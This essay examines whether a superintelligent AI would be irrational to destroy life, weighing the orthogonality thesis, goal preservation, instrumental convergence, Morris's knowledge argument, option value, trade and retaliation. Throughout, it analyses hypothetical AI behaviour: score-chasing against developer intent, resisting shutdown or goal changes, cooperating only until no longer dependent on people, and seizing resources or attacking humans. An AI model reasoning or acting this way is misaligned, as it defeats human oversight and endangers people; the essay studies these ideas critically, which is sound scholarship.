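Whether the agents acted irrationally depends on what they were trying to achieve. If their final goal was a high score, pursuing the score was instrumentally rational, as long as the method was likely to work. If their final goal was to do what their developer intended, they failed by their own standard. If they also wanted to avoid being retrained or shut down, they should have considered how the developer would react to finding out.

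We can't tell from the systems' conduct alone which of these goals they had, or whether they had stable goals at all. They failed by the developer's standard in every case.

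## Rational by whose standard?

Whether destroying the biosphere would be irrational depends on whether we judge the agent by its own goals and beliefs or by an external standard. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* describes a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Philosophers sometimes call such a person irrational because of the desire itself. Economists generally don't, and would criticize him only for pursuing it badly, for example by counting the same lawn twice.

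### Hume and the ends of action

The own-goals standard owes much to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. He held that we can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but that reason can't supply our final goals. In his view, beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A man who sees smoke coming from his kitchen will run for water only if he also wants to save something the fire threatens, such as the kitchen or himself.

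In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He thought someone with this preference would be at fault in their feelings, not their reasoning.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit was one of Hume's strongest modern opponents. In an interview, Parfit (1995) complained that much of philosophy and economics had come to accept that we can have reasons for acting but not for caring, except derivatively. We have a derivative reason to care about something when it is a means to something else, as money is for a pianist. Parfit thought facts could also give us reasons to care about things for their own sake.

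Parfit (2001) also distinguished normative reasons, which count in favor of doing something, from motivating reasons, which move us to act. Suppose someone is about to jump into a canal and hasn't noticed that it is frozen. The ice is a normative reason not to jump, but it can't motivate a person who doesn't know about it. A more observant person would be more likely to see the ice and stop.

Greater intelligence would reveal more of the reasons that exist, which seems to help the optimist. But knowing about the ice stops the jumper only because the jumper wants to avoid broken legs. Hume and Parfit disagree about whether the suffering of others could be a reason for someone who doesn't care about it at all. Even if Parfit is right that it could, we still need to know whether recognizing that reason would motivate them.

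### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and a machine with the urgent goal of being stupid probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long if it could rewrite itself.

If Hume is right, Bostrom's thesis has strong support, because no amount of knowledge could give an agent new final goals. But the thesis could also hold if Hume is wrong. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that killing is wrong, motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Or engineers might build something so unlike a human mind that it had no beliefs or desires in our sense,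 yet still steered the world towards a goal.

Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers use "rationality" in a "normatively thicker" sense, which can require an agent to respond to objective reasons as well as to pursue its goals well. He takes no position on whether they are right. Even if they are, that would not make any machine less dangerous, because one that ignored objective reasons could still be superb at prediction and planning, and those skills would make it powerful.

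However, the thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then using it to suggest that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair, because the fact that engineers could build something, such as a car without brakes, tells us little about how likely they are to build it.

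The way developers train AI provides some evidence about likelihood, which the philosopher Leonard Dung discusses in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and train a system to collect as much of it as possible. The system can become very good at collecting almost any reward. Some systems trained on video games have learned to score by moving in circles indefinitely, without playing the game as its makers intended. Becoming more skilful doesn't lead such a system to evaluate whether going in circles is worthwhile.

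Dung acknowledges that this may not hold for much broader abilities. Perhaps a machine could learn to handle the full range of complex real-world tasks only if its developers rewarded certain kinds of behavior. Intelligence would then place some limits on a machine's goals. But the optimist would still have to show that every goal within those limits included some concern for living things.

### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

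In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gives his best-known example of an irrational desire. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Once Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

Most people would call this man irrational, and a follower of Hume can partly explain why. On Monday the man might pay €10 to swap a slightly painful filling on Wednesday for an excruciating one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay €100 to cancel it. He could have foreseen this, so he predictably wastes money by acting on his preferences.

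But suppose the dentist doesn't allow cancellations. The man then loses no money by changing his mind, and his choice on Monday serves the preferences he has on Monday. He still seems irrational. The natural explanation is that his preference is arbitrary, since he knows that pain feels no different on a Tuesday.

One could use the same reasoning to defend living things. A machine that cared about the suffering of people in one country but not about identical suffering elsewhere would also be drawing an arbitrary line, as would one that protected dogs but was indifferent to wolves. If better reasoners notice such lines and remove them, a machine that started out caring about a few living things might come to care about many more.

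This is a good argument about agents that already care about something relevant. It doesn't work on the pi-computing agent, which makes no arbitrary distinction because it is indifferent to all pain on every day. It could also have the wrong result, because an agent can remove an arbitrary distinction by caring about fewer things, as the machine that protects dogs could treat like cases alike by no longer protecting dogs.

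Knowing that a preference is arbitrary may not be enough to change it. The man could agree that there is nothing special about Tuesdays and still feel no concern about the next one. His preference would change only if he wanted his preferences to be less arbitrary, or if his mind worked in such a way that recognizing the arbitrariness changed what he cared about. Bostrom accepts that the man may not be fully rational, but denies that he must be unintelligent.

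### The Kantian argument

The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that morality was built into rational agency. Müller and Cannon (2021) write in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that, on Kant's view, greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it.

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth developed a well-known argument of this kind, which runs roughly as follows. Anyone who acts for a purpose needs to be alive and free to act, so they must regard their own life and freedom as good. They must therefore hold that others ought not to take these away. They base this claim only on being an agent with purposes, so they must accept the same claim from every other agent with purposes. Attacking other agents would mean denying them a claim that one makes for oneself on the same grounds.

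The argument's strength is that it doesn't assume the agent is kind. If it worked, it would apply even to the pi-computing agent, which needs to keep running to compute. By acting, the agent would already have committed itself to the external standard, and a better reasoner would be more likely to notice that commitment.

The argument's weak point is the step from needing something to claiming that others ought not to take it. A chess player wants to keep her queen, but she doesn't think her opponent is wrong to capture it. She can consistently protect her queen while attacking his. Similarly, the pi-computing agent can want to stay switched on, predict that people will try to switch it off, and stop them, without believing that they ought to leave it alone. Since it makes no moral claim of its own, consistency doesn't require it to respect people's moral claims.

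Suppose the agent did make such a claim and then realized it was contradicting itself. It would have a motive to change only if it cared about consistency or if the contradiction hindered its other goals. A human philosopher might be ashamed of it, but we can't assume that a machine would be.

Even a successful Kantian argument would protect only agents, meaning people and perhaps some other animals. It would give a machine no direct reason to spare grasses, fungi or bacteria, so it is better suited to preventing human extinction than the destruction of biological life.

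### Discovering that suffering is bad

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They might say, for example, that slavery was wrong even when most people approved of it. If they are right, a machine that surpassed us in mathematics and physics might also surpass us in ethics. It might discover that suffering is bad and that killing almost everything alive would be terribly wrong.

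Dung discusses a related argument by the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant facts may depend on each other, and he points to research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers might find it hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. His argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because he doesn't claim that an intelligent machine without morality is impossible. But the dependence he describes would make such a machine less likely.

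Dung replies that these arguments are about the ability to reason morally, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. A machine might know what is right without being motivated to do it. It might give the best available answers to questions about what one ought to do, and even write excellent papers on ethics, while wanting only to make paperclips.

The realist can close this gap by adding moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. The argument then needs three claims: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligent machine would know them, and knowing them would motivate it.

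Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, about 65 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. A survey can't settle whether both views are true, but the optimist relies on a combination that most specialists probably don't accept.

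Internalism may not offer protection anyway. Its critics point to amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well and can advise others, but feel no motivation to follow the advice themselves. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but say they aren't making a sincere moral judgement when they call something wrong. Dung applies this to a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. The internalist must conclude that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that wouldn't stop it from killing.

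Many philosophers accept only a weaker form of internalism, which holds that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might be neither, and even if a moral judgement did motivate it, a stronger desire for paperclips could outweigh that motive.

A realist could still make the psychological claim that fully understanding what pain is like would be enough to make any mind want to prevent it. That is a substantial prediction, and if true, it would connect understanding to motivation. But people might be moved by this understanding because they are averse to pain themselves and sympathize with others, and a machine might have neither the aversion nor the sympathy.

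### Could a superintelligence question its goals?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accuse pessimists of using "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the usual case for worrying about AI as an argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Pessimists conclude that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning it could lead to our extinction.

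Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on one reading of "intelligence", but the two readings differ. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see it as a waste of a life. A general superintelligence should be able to reflect on its goals and change them too.

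If both premises instead refer to instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous. A chess program can play brilliantly and know nothing about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to look beyond the game and realize that it needs electricity or that its opponent can be bribed. Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the army should be trying to do and may give up a battle to win the war. They suspect that any machine able to take the wider view could also reconsider its goals.

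Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Pessimists expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they apparently don't expect it to realize that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to expect the first two realizations but not the others.

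They consider four ways to defend it: an intelligent agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect on them but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the new ones. They object that all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

A pessimist could also say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting, or that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon reply that these are substantial extra assumptions, which anyone who relies on them must defend. This seems fair, but the optimist must also defend the assumption that insight would bring motivation.

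Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental machine could cause very great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they don't conclude that AI is safe.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He answers the four possibilities as follows:

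- A superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goals, because by definition it can do whatever kinds of thinking we can.
- It might or might not do so often. It would constantly reconsider its instrumental goals, but how often it reconsidered its final goals might depend on its design.
- It would rarely or never revise its final goals, except in unusual situations.
- If it did revise them, it would act on the new ones, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

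The argument depends mostly on the third answer. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and which considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and because it still has its original goal, that standard is how many paperclips each would produce. If, to use invented figures, it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal.

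People sometimes reason in the same way. If a doctor offered a devoted violinist a treatment that would make her lose interest in music and love golf instead, she would probably refuse, even if she believed she would be just as happy afterwards. She would judge the offer by what she loves now, and it would mean a life with much less music.

The same reasoning would make a machine that wanted to preserve ecosystems refuse to become a paperclip maximizer. Goal preservation therefore protects whatever goal a machine has when it becomes able to resist changes to it, whether or not that goal is destructive.

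Häggström also answers the charge that the line between thoughts is arbitrary. The Go machine can consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but it needn't accept them all. One is that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. If "utility" means the number of games the machine wins, this is false, and the machine will reject it as it would any other false claim. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the machine may agree that the claim is true, but it still won't care.

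The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't get past its narrow outlook and see that preserving ecosystems is worthier by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that if a machine did this, its final goal would never have been making paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then do that".

### When an agent would change its goals

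Häggström describes one situation in which the machine would choose to become a conservationist. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the machine and threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across, unless the machine adopts its captor's goal. If the machine agrees, the captor promises to maintain a heap of 100 million billion paperclips, the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

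Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others could verify that it would keep its promises. It might want to please or frustrate others who have preferences about its goals. It might already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, or it might delete part of a complicated goal that took a lot of storage and rarely mattered. In each case, its present goals give it a reason to change, so it doesn't have to discover that the new goal is better by an external standard.

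Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally rational if it takes suitable means to the ends it has. An agent that still has a goal hasn't yet abandoned it, and once it abandons the goal, it no longer needs to take any means to it. So they argue that the agent never fails to take the required means to an end it has.

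This may be right about goals that fade without any decision. Someone who gradually loses interest in stamps makes no mistake by not buying them. But if an agent can choose whether to rewrite its goals, rewriting them is an action like any other. An agent that maximizes expected utility would judge the consequences by its present goals, and would usually find that rewriting would serve those goals poorly. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to study agents whose basic desires are chosen at random, and also finds that instrumental rationality favors preserving those desires.

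Even if Southan and colleagues are right, they show only that abandoning a goal would be permissible. The optimist's argument requires the machine to have a reason to abandon a destructive goal and replace it with one that protects life.

A better objection to Häggström is that many agents don't have one clear final goal. He suggests that people change their goals more readily partly because they don't know exactly what their final goals are, if they have any. Today's language models may be similar, since their preferences shift with the wording of a question. An agent with several loosely ranked concerns can use some of them to judge the others. For example, a machine that cared somewhat about paperclips, honesty and the people it worked with might decide it had been giving paperclips too much weight.

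Müller and Cannon's account of reflection fits an agent like this better than a pure paperclip maximizer. But the agent's conclusions will depend on what it cared about to begin with. If none of its concerns gives it a reason to value living things, we have no grounds for expecting reflection to give it one.

### Häggström's concession

Häggström admits that his argument could fail if moral realism is true, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the objective moral truth, and learning it compels the agent to act on it. All three conditions would have to hold, and he calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

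If the Tall Order is true, the paperclip machine would give up its goal unless making paperclips happened to be morally right. Häggström also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular. He had argued that a machine that changed its goal for moral reasons never really had the goal of making paperclips. But this assumes that a superintelligent machine could have such a stable final goal, which is doubtful if the Tall Order is true.

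He is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, so he treats it as something that lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 10 percent, and the Tall Order has a 30 percent chance of being true and would prevent every catastrophe. The overall risk would then fall to 7 percent. (The 30 percent is only an illustration.)

There may also be a position between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of a machine's goals as moving through a space of possible goals and perhaps settling somewhere. They could settle almost anywhere according to the orthogonality thesis, but in only one place according to the Tall Order. If there are a few such places, designers would have less freedom to choose a machine's goals, and would need to start those goals near a place where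 living things survive.

The Tall Order wouldn't guarantee that living things survived, because morality might not require it. If only pleasure mattered, a perfectly moral machine might convert all available matter into "hedonium", Bostrom's term for whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains would be an inefficient use of that matter. If only preventing suffering mattered, the machine might judge a lifeless planet better than one where animals starve and eat each other alive. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate that position.

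An optimist who relies on objective morality must therefore also claim that the correct morality forbids destroying biological life. Moral philosophers have defended theories that conflict with this claim, though many people would find it obvious.

### Making harm irrational by definition

Another way to defend the irrationality claim is to define rationality so that harming living things counts against it. Luis A. Pineda, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, does roughly this in *Entropy, Computing and Rationality* (2020). He proposes that an agent is rational to the degree that its actions help it survive and improve living conditions for itself and for other agents in its environment. In his view, behavior is irrational when it harms "the agent and/or the environment" or makes life worse for them.

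By this definition, destroying the biosphere is irrational, but we can't use the definition to predict whether a machine will do it. Suppose two machines have the same abilities and one of them kills everything on Earth. We could call that machine irrational only because we knew what it had done. Pineda himself writes that we can objectively measure how rational behavior is only by its consequences for the agent and its surroundings.

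The definition is also unclear when interests conflict. A fox that eats a rabbit improves its own condition but kills the rabbit. A farmer who drains a marsh feeds her family but kills the frogs. Pineda says that harm to the agent "and/or" the environment is irrational, but he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. A paperclip machine that thrived while everything else died would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

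Pineda makes testable predictions, but they concern entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For example, he expects the brains of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder to show less entropy than normal. Such results could support his theory of how minds work, but they wouldn't show that intelligent agents avoid harming their environment.

To turn the definition into a prediction, the optimist would have to claim that agents become less harmful as they become more capable. The studies of reasoning and consistency wouldn't support this, because they didn't score participants on whether they spared other living things. Human history is discouraging, since people are far more capable than other animals and have driven many of them to extinction.

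### Intelligence and crime

Among humans, however, criminologists have long found that people with higher IQ scores tend to have fewer criminal convictions. This doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because the correlation has many exceptions, such as brilliant swindlers, who combine high intelligence with bad goals. But the correlation is worth explaining if we want to know which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely.

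In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three reasons intelligent agents might behave well: it serves their other goals, they have a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or they value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman argue that unless people deliberately design for benevolence, none of these is likely to arise in highly intelligent AI or be enough to make it benevolent.

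The first link could explain much of the difference in crime. Intelligent people tend to have better-paid legal work and more to lose from a prison sentence, and they may foresee the consequences more clearly. They may also be better at avoiding conviction. A machine that no police force could stop would have much less to lose by behaving badly. The other two links may matter too, but intelligence can help most people act on sympathy they already have, and we can't assume that a machine starts with any.

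Dung reports a similar observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. This is some evidence that intelligence and moral judgement go together in people, although some of the scientists who didn't support the regime were among its intended victims and so had other reasons to oppose it. Dung names the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Heisenberg was a leading figure in Germany's wartime nuclear research, so his support alone could have mattered a great deal.

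## Would destroying life defeat the agent's own goals?

Even if no external standard would motivate a machine, the optimist can still argue that destroying the living world would be bad for the machine itself. A machine that doesn't care about forests may still have a use for them. On this reading, destruction serves the machine's goals only if the resources it gains and the dangers it removes outweigh the services and knowledge it loses, plus the effort and risk of the attempt. Otherwise, destruction is irrational.

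Optimists argue that destroying life would do an AI more harm than good. They say it would need human industry, living things hold knowledge, people could trade with it or fight back, and it would give up very little by sparing Earth. Pessimists reply that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to take resources and remove threats.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom argues that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals. This is called instrumental convergence. His list includes surviving, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to compute pi and one whose goal is to paint the moon would both do better with more energy, and neither could do anything if it were switched off. People might threaten such a machine,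 and their bodies contain useful matter. In a line that Gallow quotes, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Gallow objects that a thing can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to make it, because that would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way and invent new technology.

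Gallow tests Bostrom's idea on agents with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two options with different consequences, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. When it has more options or faces a series of choices, it is somewhat more likely to preserve its desires, keep more choices open for later, and choose options with predictable results.

Predictability matters because a gamble averages outcomes the agent would love with outcomes it would hate, so its expected utility is usually middling. An option whose outcome is certain is more often the best or the worst available. The effect is modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses the most predictable of three options about 38 percent of the time and the least predictable about 29 percent.

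None of these tendencies is a general drive to survive or gather resources. A plan to gain power has the advantage of leaving more choices for later, but its results are harder to predict, which counts against it. Gallow says he has no idea which effect will be stronger in a particular decision. He concludes that the tendencies he found support predictions of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

His results don't give us a reason to expect an agent to spare life either. He also proves that in a single choice among *n* options, an agent with random desires has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of choosing any given option. If the options are to destroy the biosphere, protect it or ignore it, the chance of destruction is at least 25 percent. With 11 options, the minimum is only about 0.1 percent. This minimum depends so much on how we divide up the options that we shouldn't treat it as a forecast.

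Random desires also have no pattern, so an agent with them might love a world with a million paperclips and hate a world with a million and one. A goal like "compute more digits of pi" is much more regular, and extra computers would help with it in almost any circumstances. Instrumental convergence therefore seems more plausible for regular goals like this one than for desires in general.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of Bostrom's idea. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one café sells tea and coffee, and an otherwise identical café also sells juice, a customer whose tastes we don't know is more likely to choose the second, because she loses nothing by going there and might want juice. Similarly, an agent that survives can usually do nothing, which has roughly the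 same result as being dead, but it can also do other things.

Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely work like this, because pursuing one option usually rules out others. So knowing that power is useful often isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are also the agents people worry about most.

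His reasoning can also support sparing living things. A machine that spares a forest can still clear it later, but may be unable to restore the forest after clearing it. If sparing life took no resources and living things posed no threat, sparing them would keep every option open, and a machine with unknown goals would be more likely than not to spare them. But living things use land and sunlight, and people might interfere with the machine's plans.

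A machine might also want some power without wanting all of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that nation-states seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. The comparison is fair if the machine has some similar concern, or if conquest would take a lot of resources.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem. Convergence arguments claim that certain things promote most goals, so they need to explain what "promoting" a goal means. If this only means raising the probability of achieving the goal, it doesn't show that most agents with the goal will pursue those things. A lottery ticket slightly raises the probability that you can afford a world cruise, but this doesn't show that most people who want a cruise will buy lottery tickets.

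### Dependence on people and ecosystems

Today's AI systems could not keep running for long without people. Workers mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and replace the parts that fail. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow might last only until a power station ran out of fuel. For now, any AI that wants to keep running has a strong reason to keep people alive, whether or not it cares about them.

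Morris acknowledges this dependence but expects an advanced AI to escape it. She imagines it leaving the power grid for solar cells, nuclear fusion or artificial photosynthesis, and adopting a modular design so that a shortage of one material can't cripple it. If she is right, the AI's dependence on human industry will stop protecting us just as the AI becomes most capable. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to cooperate until it no longer needed us, so we could infer little from its good behavior before then about what it would do later.

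Machines depend even less on wild nature. A computer needs electricity and cooling, but not pollen or fertile soil. An AI that still needed human workers would also need the farms that feed them, but a great many wild species could disappear without leaving it short of workers.

Morris warns against judging a creature's importance by its intelligence. Bees have tiny brains, but people who kill them with pesticides damage their own food supply. A more intelligent agent might avoid harming itself by mistake in this way. But bees matter to us because we need food, and a machine that runs on sunlight would not have that reason to protect them.

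### Morris's argument from knowledge

Morris's main argument for preserving humanity, which doesn't depend on our labor, starts from the claim that every intelligent system needs continued existence, autonomy and a supply of new information. She concludes that an intelligent machine will pursue knowledge whatever its other goals.

She blames most of the hostility we see in AI systems on competitive habits they pick up from us, through the text we train them on and the situations we put them in. A machine that got its energy from sunlight, as a tree does, would not need to prey on anyone and could treat other minds as sources of information. She thinks living minds are especially good sources because they keep adapting to one another in ways nobody can fully predict. Planets where this happens also seem to be extremely rare.

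Morris then argues that human experience is a kind of knowledge that a machine can't verify from outside. She relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson about Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about the color blue. When Mary goes outside and sees the sky, she seems to learn for the first time what blue looks like. Morris concludes that nobody can acquire this knowledge without having the experience.

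Morris leaves open the possibility that machines could have experiences, but she argues that a machine couldn't check whether its experiences gave it the same insights as ours, so it couldn't know what it would lose by replacing us. She argues that when a loss can't be undone and nobody can tell how large it would be, the safest rational policy is to preserve the beings who have the knowledge. The machine should also leave them free, because forcing people to share what they know, or merging their minds with its own, could destroy the variety that makes them valuable.

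If people threatened the machine, Morris would expect it to fight back, but only until the threat was over.

This argument relies on the machine's uncertainty about what it might lose. One strength is that the machine doesn't have to be kind, admire human intelligence or accept a particular theory of consciousness.

The argument is weaker when it moves from saying that an agent needs some information to saying that it values every kind. A taxi driver needs to know the streets, but she has no reason to learn her passengers' blood types. Tarsney mentions a well-known theorem that information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility if it takes no resources to get, since the agent can always ignore it. But keeping billions of people alive does take resources, and information that couldn't improve any of the agent's choices has no instrumental value. The pi-computing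 agent has good reason to think that knowing what blue looks like won't help it find more digits.

Living on sunlight doesn't make an organism harmless either. Morris acknowledges that plants compete for light and water, though less aggressively than animals fight over food. Even so, a tall tree can kill the seedlings beneath it by shading them. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time. A machine that ran on sunlight would compete directly with plants, because a solar panel and a leaf can't both use the same light.

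The argument may also protect far fewer living things than Morris hopes. If the machine values human experience, it could keep a few thousand people and let the rest die. Each additional person might add something, but the billionth experience of drinking coffee presumably adds less than the second. Morris could reply that captive people would lack the autonomy she thinks knowledge requires, and that microbes and other humble creatures may be valuable in ways we can't measure. These are reasons to keep a larger and freer sample, but they don't show the machine would need the whole biosphere.

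Her exception for threats would cover many ordinary safety measures. In the second part of her paper, she includes new constraints on a system's behavior and limits on its actions among the signs of a threat to its autonomy. She does propose that, to avoid fighting, either side pause a threatening action until both agree that it is safe. But a machine much stronger than us would respect our veto only if doing so served its goals.

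Precaution can also be a reason to attack, because a machine that let people destroy it would suffer an irreversible loss too. Suppose human knowledge has a 1 percent chance of being worth 100 to the machine, while leaving people free carries a 1 percent risk of a defeat in which it would lose 1,000. Leaving them free then has an expected benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 10.

### The value of waiting

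A more general argument for caution is that the machine might learn something if it waited. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a wild area. They showed that if you expect to learn more later, you have an extra reason not to act now, because acting gives up the chance to use what you learn. This is true even if you don't mind taking risks.

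For example, suppose that using the Earth now would be worth 5 to a machine. There is a probability *p* that living things will turn out to be worth 100 to it, and otherwise they are worth nothing. If the machine waits to find out and they prove worthless, it can still use the Earth, but the delay reduces the value from 5 to 4.5. The expected value of waiting is therefore

100*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*).

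This is more than 5 if *p* is above about 0.5 percent. If the machine had to choose immediately between using the Earth and preserving it forever, preservation would be better only if *p* was above 5 percent. Being able to decide later lowers the threshold for sparing life to about a tenth of that.

This seems to be the best reason for a purely self-interested machine to spare living things, at least for a while. Its strength depends on how much the machine would lose by waiting. If rivals might take much of the Earth in the meantime, so that waiting reduced the 5 to 2, *p* would have to be above about 3 percent.

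The machine might also be able to keep the knowledge without keeping the living things. Suppose *p* is 10 percent, and for a cost of 0.5 the machine can make a scan that captures 99 percent of whatever life is worth. If it scans everything and then uses the Earth, its expected value is

5 − 0.5 + 0.1 × 99 = 14.4.

If it waits, its expected value is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 14.05.

The agent therefore does slightly better by scanning living things and then destroying them. People have done something similar with the smallpox virus, which they eliminated from the wild while keeping samples in two laboratories.

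Morris's point about verification matters here because the machine would do better to wait if it thought there was more than about a 3.5 percent chance that its scan had missed everything of value. But it could reduce the risk of losing what the scan missed by also keeping some living specimens, as zoos and seed banks do.

Her argument makes waiting less valuable in another way. Arrow and Fisher's extra benefit comes from learning something before deciding. If a machine can never find out from outside what human experience is worth, waiting won't help it learn this. It would have to decide without knowing whether to preserve us forever, and in the example *p* would have to be above 5 percent, instead of 0.5 percent, to justify preserving us.

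Even when waiting is rational, it may only postpone the destruction. If *p* is 10 percent, nine times out of ten the machine discovers that living things are worthless to it and uses the Earth anyway. For the pi-computing agent, *p* may be so low that it has no reason to wait.

### Trade

People might pay a machine to leave them alone. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to support this idea, because it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

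Yudkowsky gives an example of trade between two countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

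However, this compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and a powerful machine could also take what we own. A farmer's work might be worth 3 a day to the machine, while the machine could use his field to produce 50 a day. The farmer could then never earn enough to pay for the use of his field. Yudkowsky makes the same point about horses. They could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay, and some went to glue factories.

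Trade could still protect people who offered something the machine couldn't get more easily elsewhere. If Morris is right about human experience, it might be one such thing. But most living things can't bargain, so their survival would depend on people including them in the deal.

### Retaliation

Taking the farmer's field makes sense only if he can't put up much of a fight. Suppose living alongside people is worth 60 to a machine, attacking them and winning is worth 100, and attacking and losing is worth 0. The machine should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent.

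Greater capability might make peace more attractive. A machine strong enough to defeat us might be able to build its own power stations in places nobody else wanted, instead of fighting over ours. If that raised the value of peace from 60 to 95, the machine would need a better than 95 percent chance of winning for an attack to make sense.

But greater capability also improves the machine's chance of winning. If that chance is 99 percent, the machine should attack in both cases. Retaliation is therefore a good deterrent against a machine about as strong as we are, but it works poorly against the more capable machines that pessimists worry about most.

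It also protects only what people are willing to defend. A company can drain a marsh without starting a war, and a machine that gradually replaced wild land with solar panels might not start one either.

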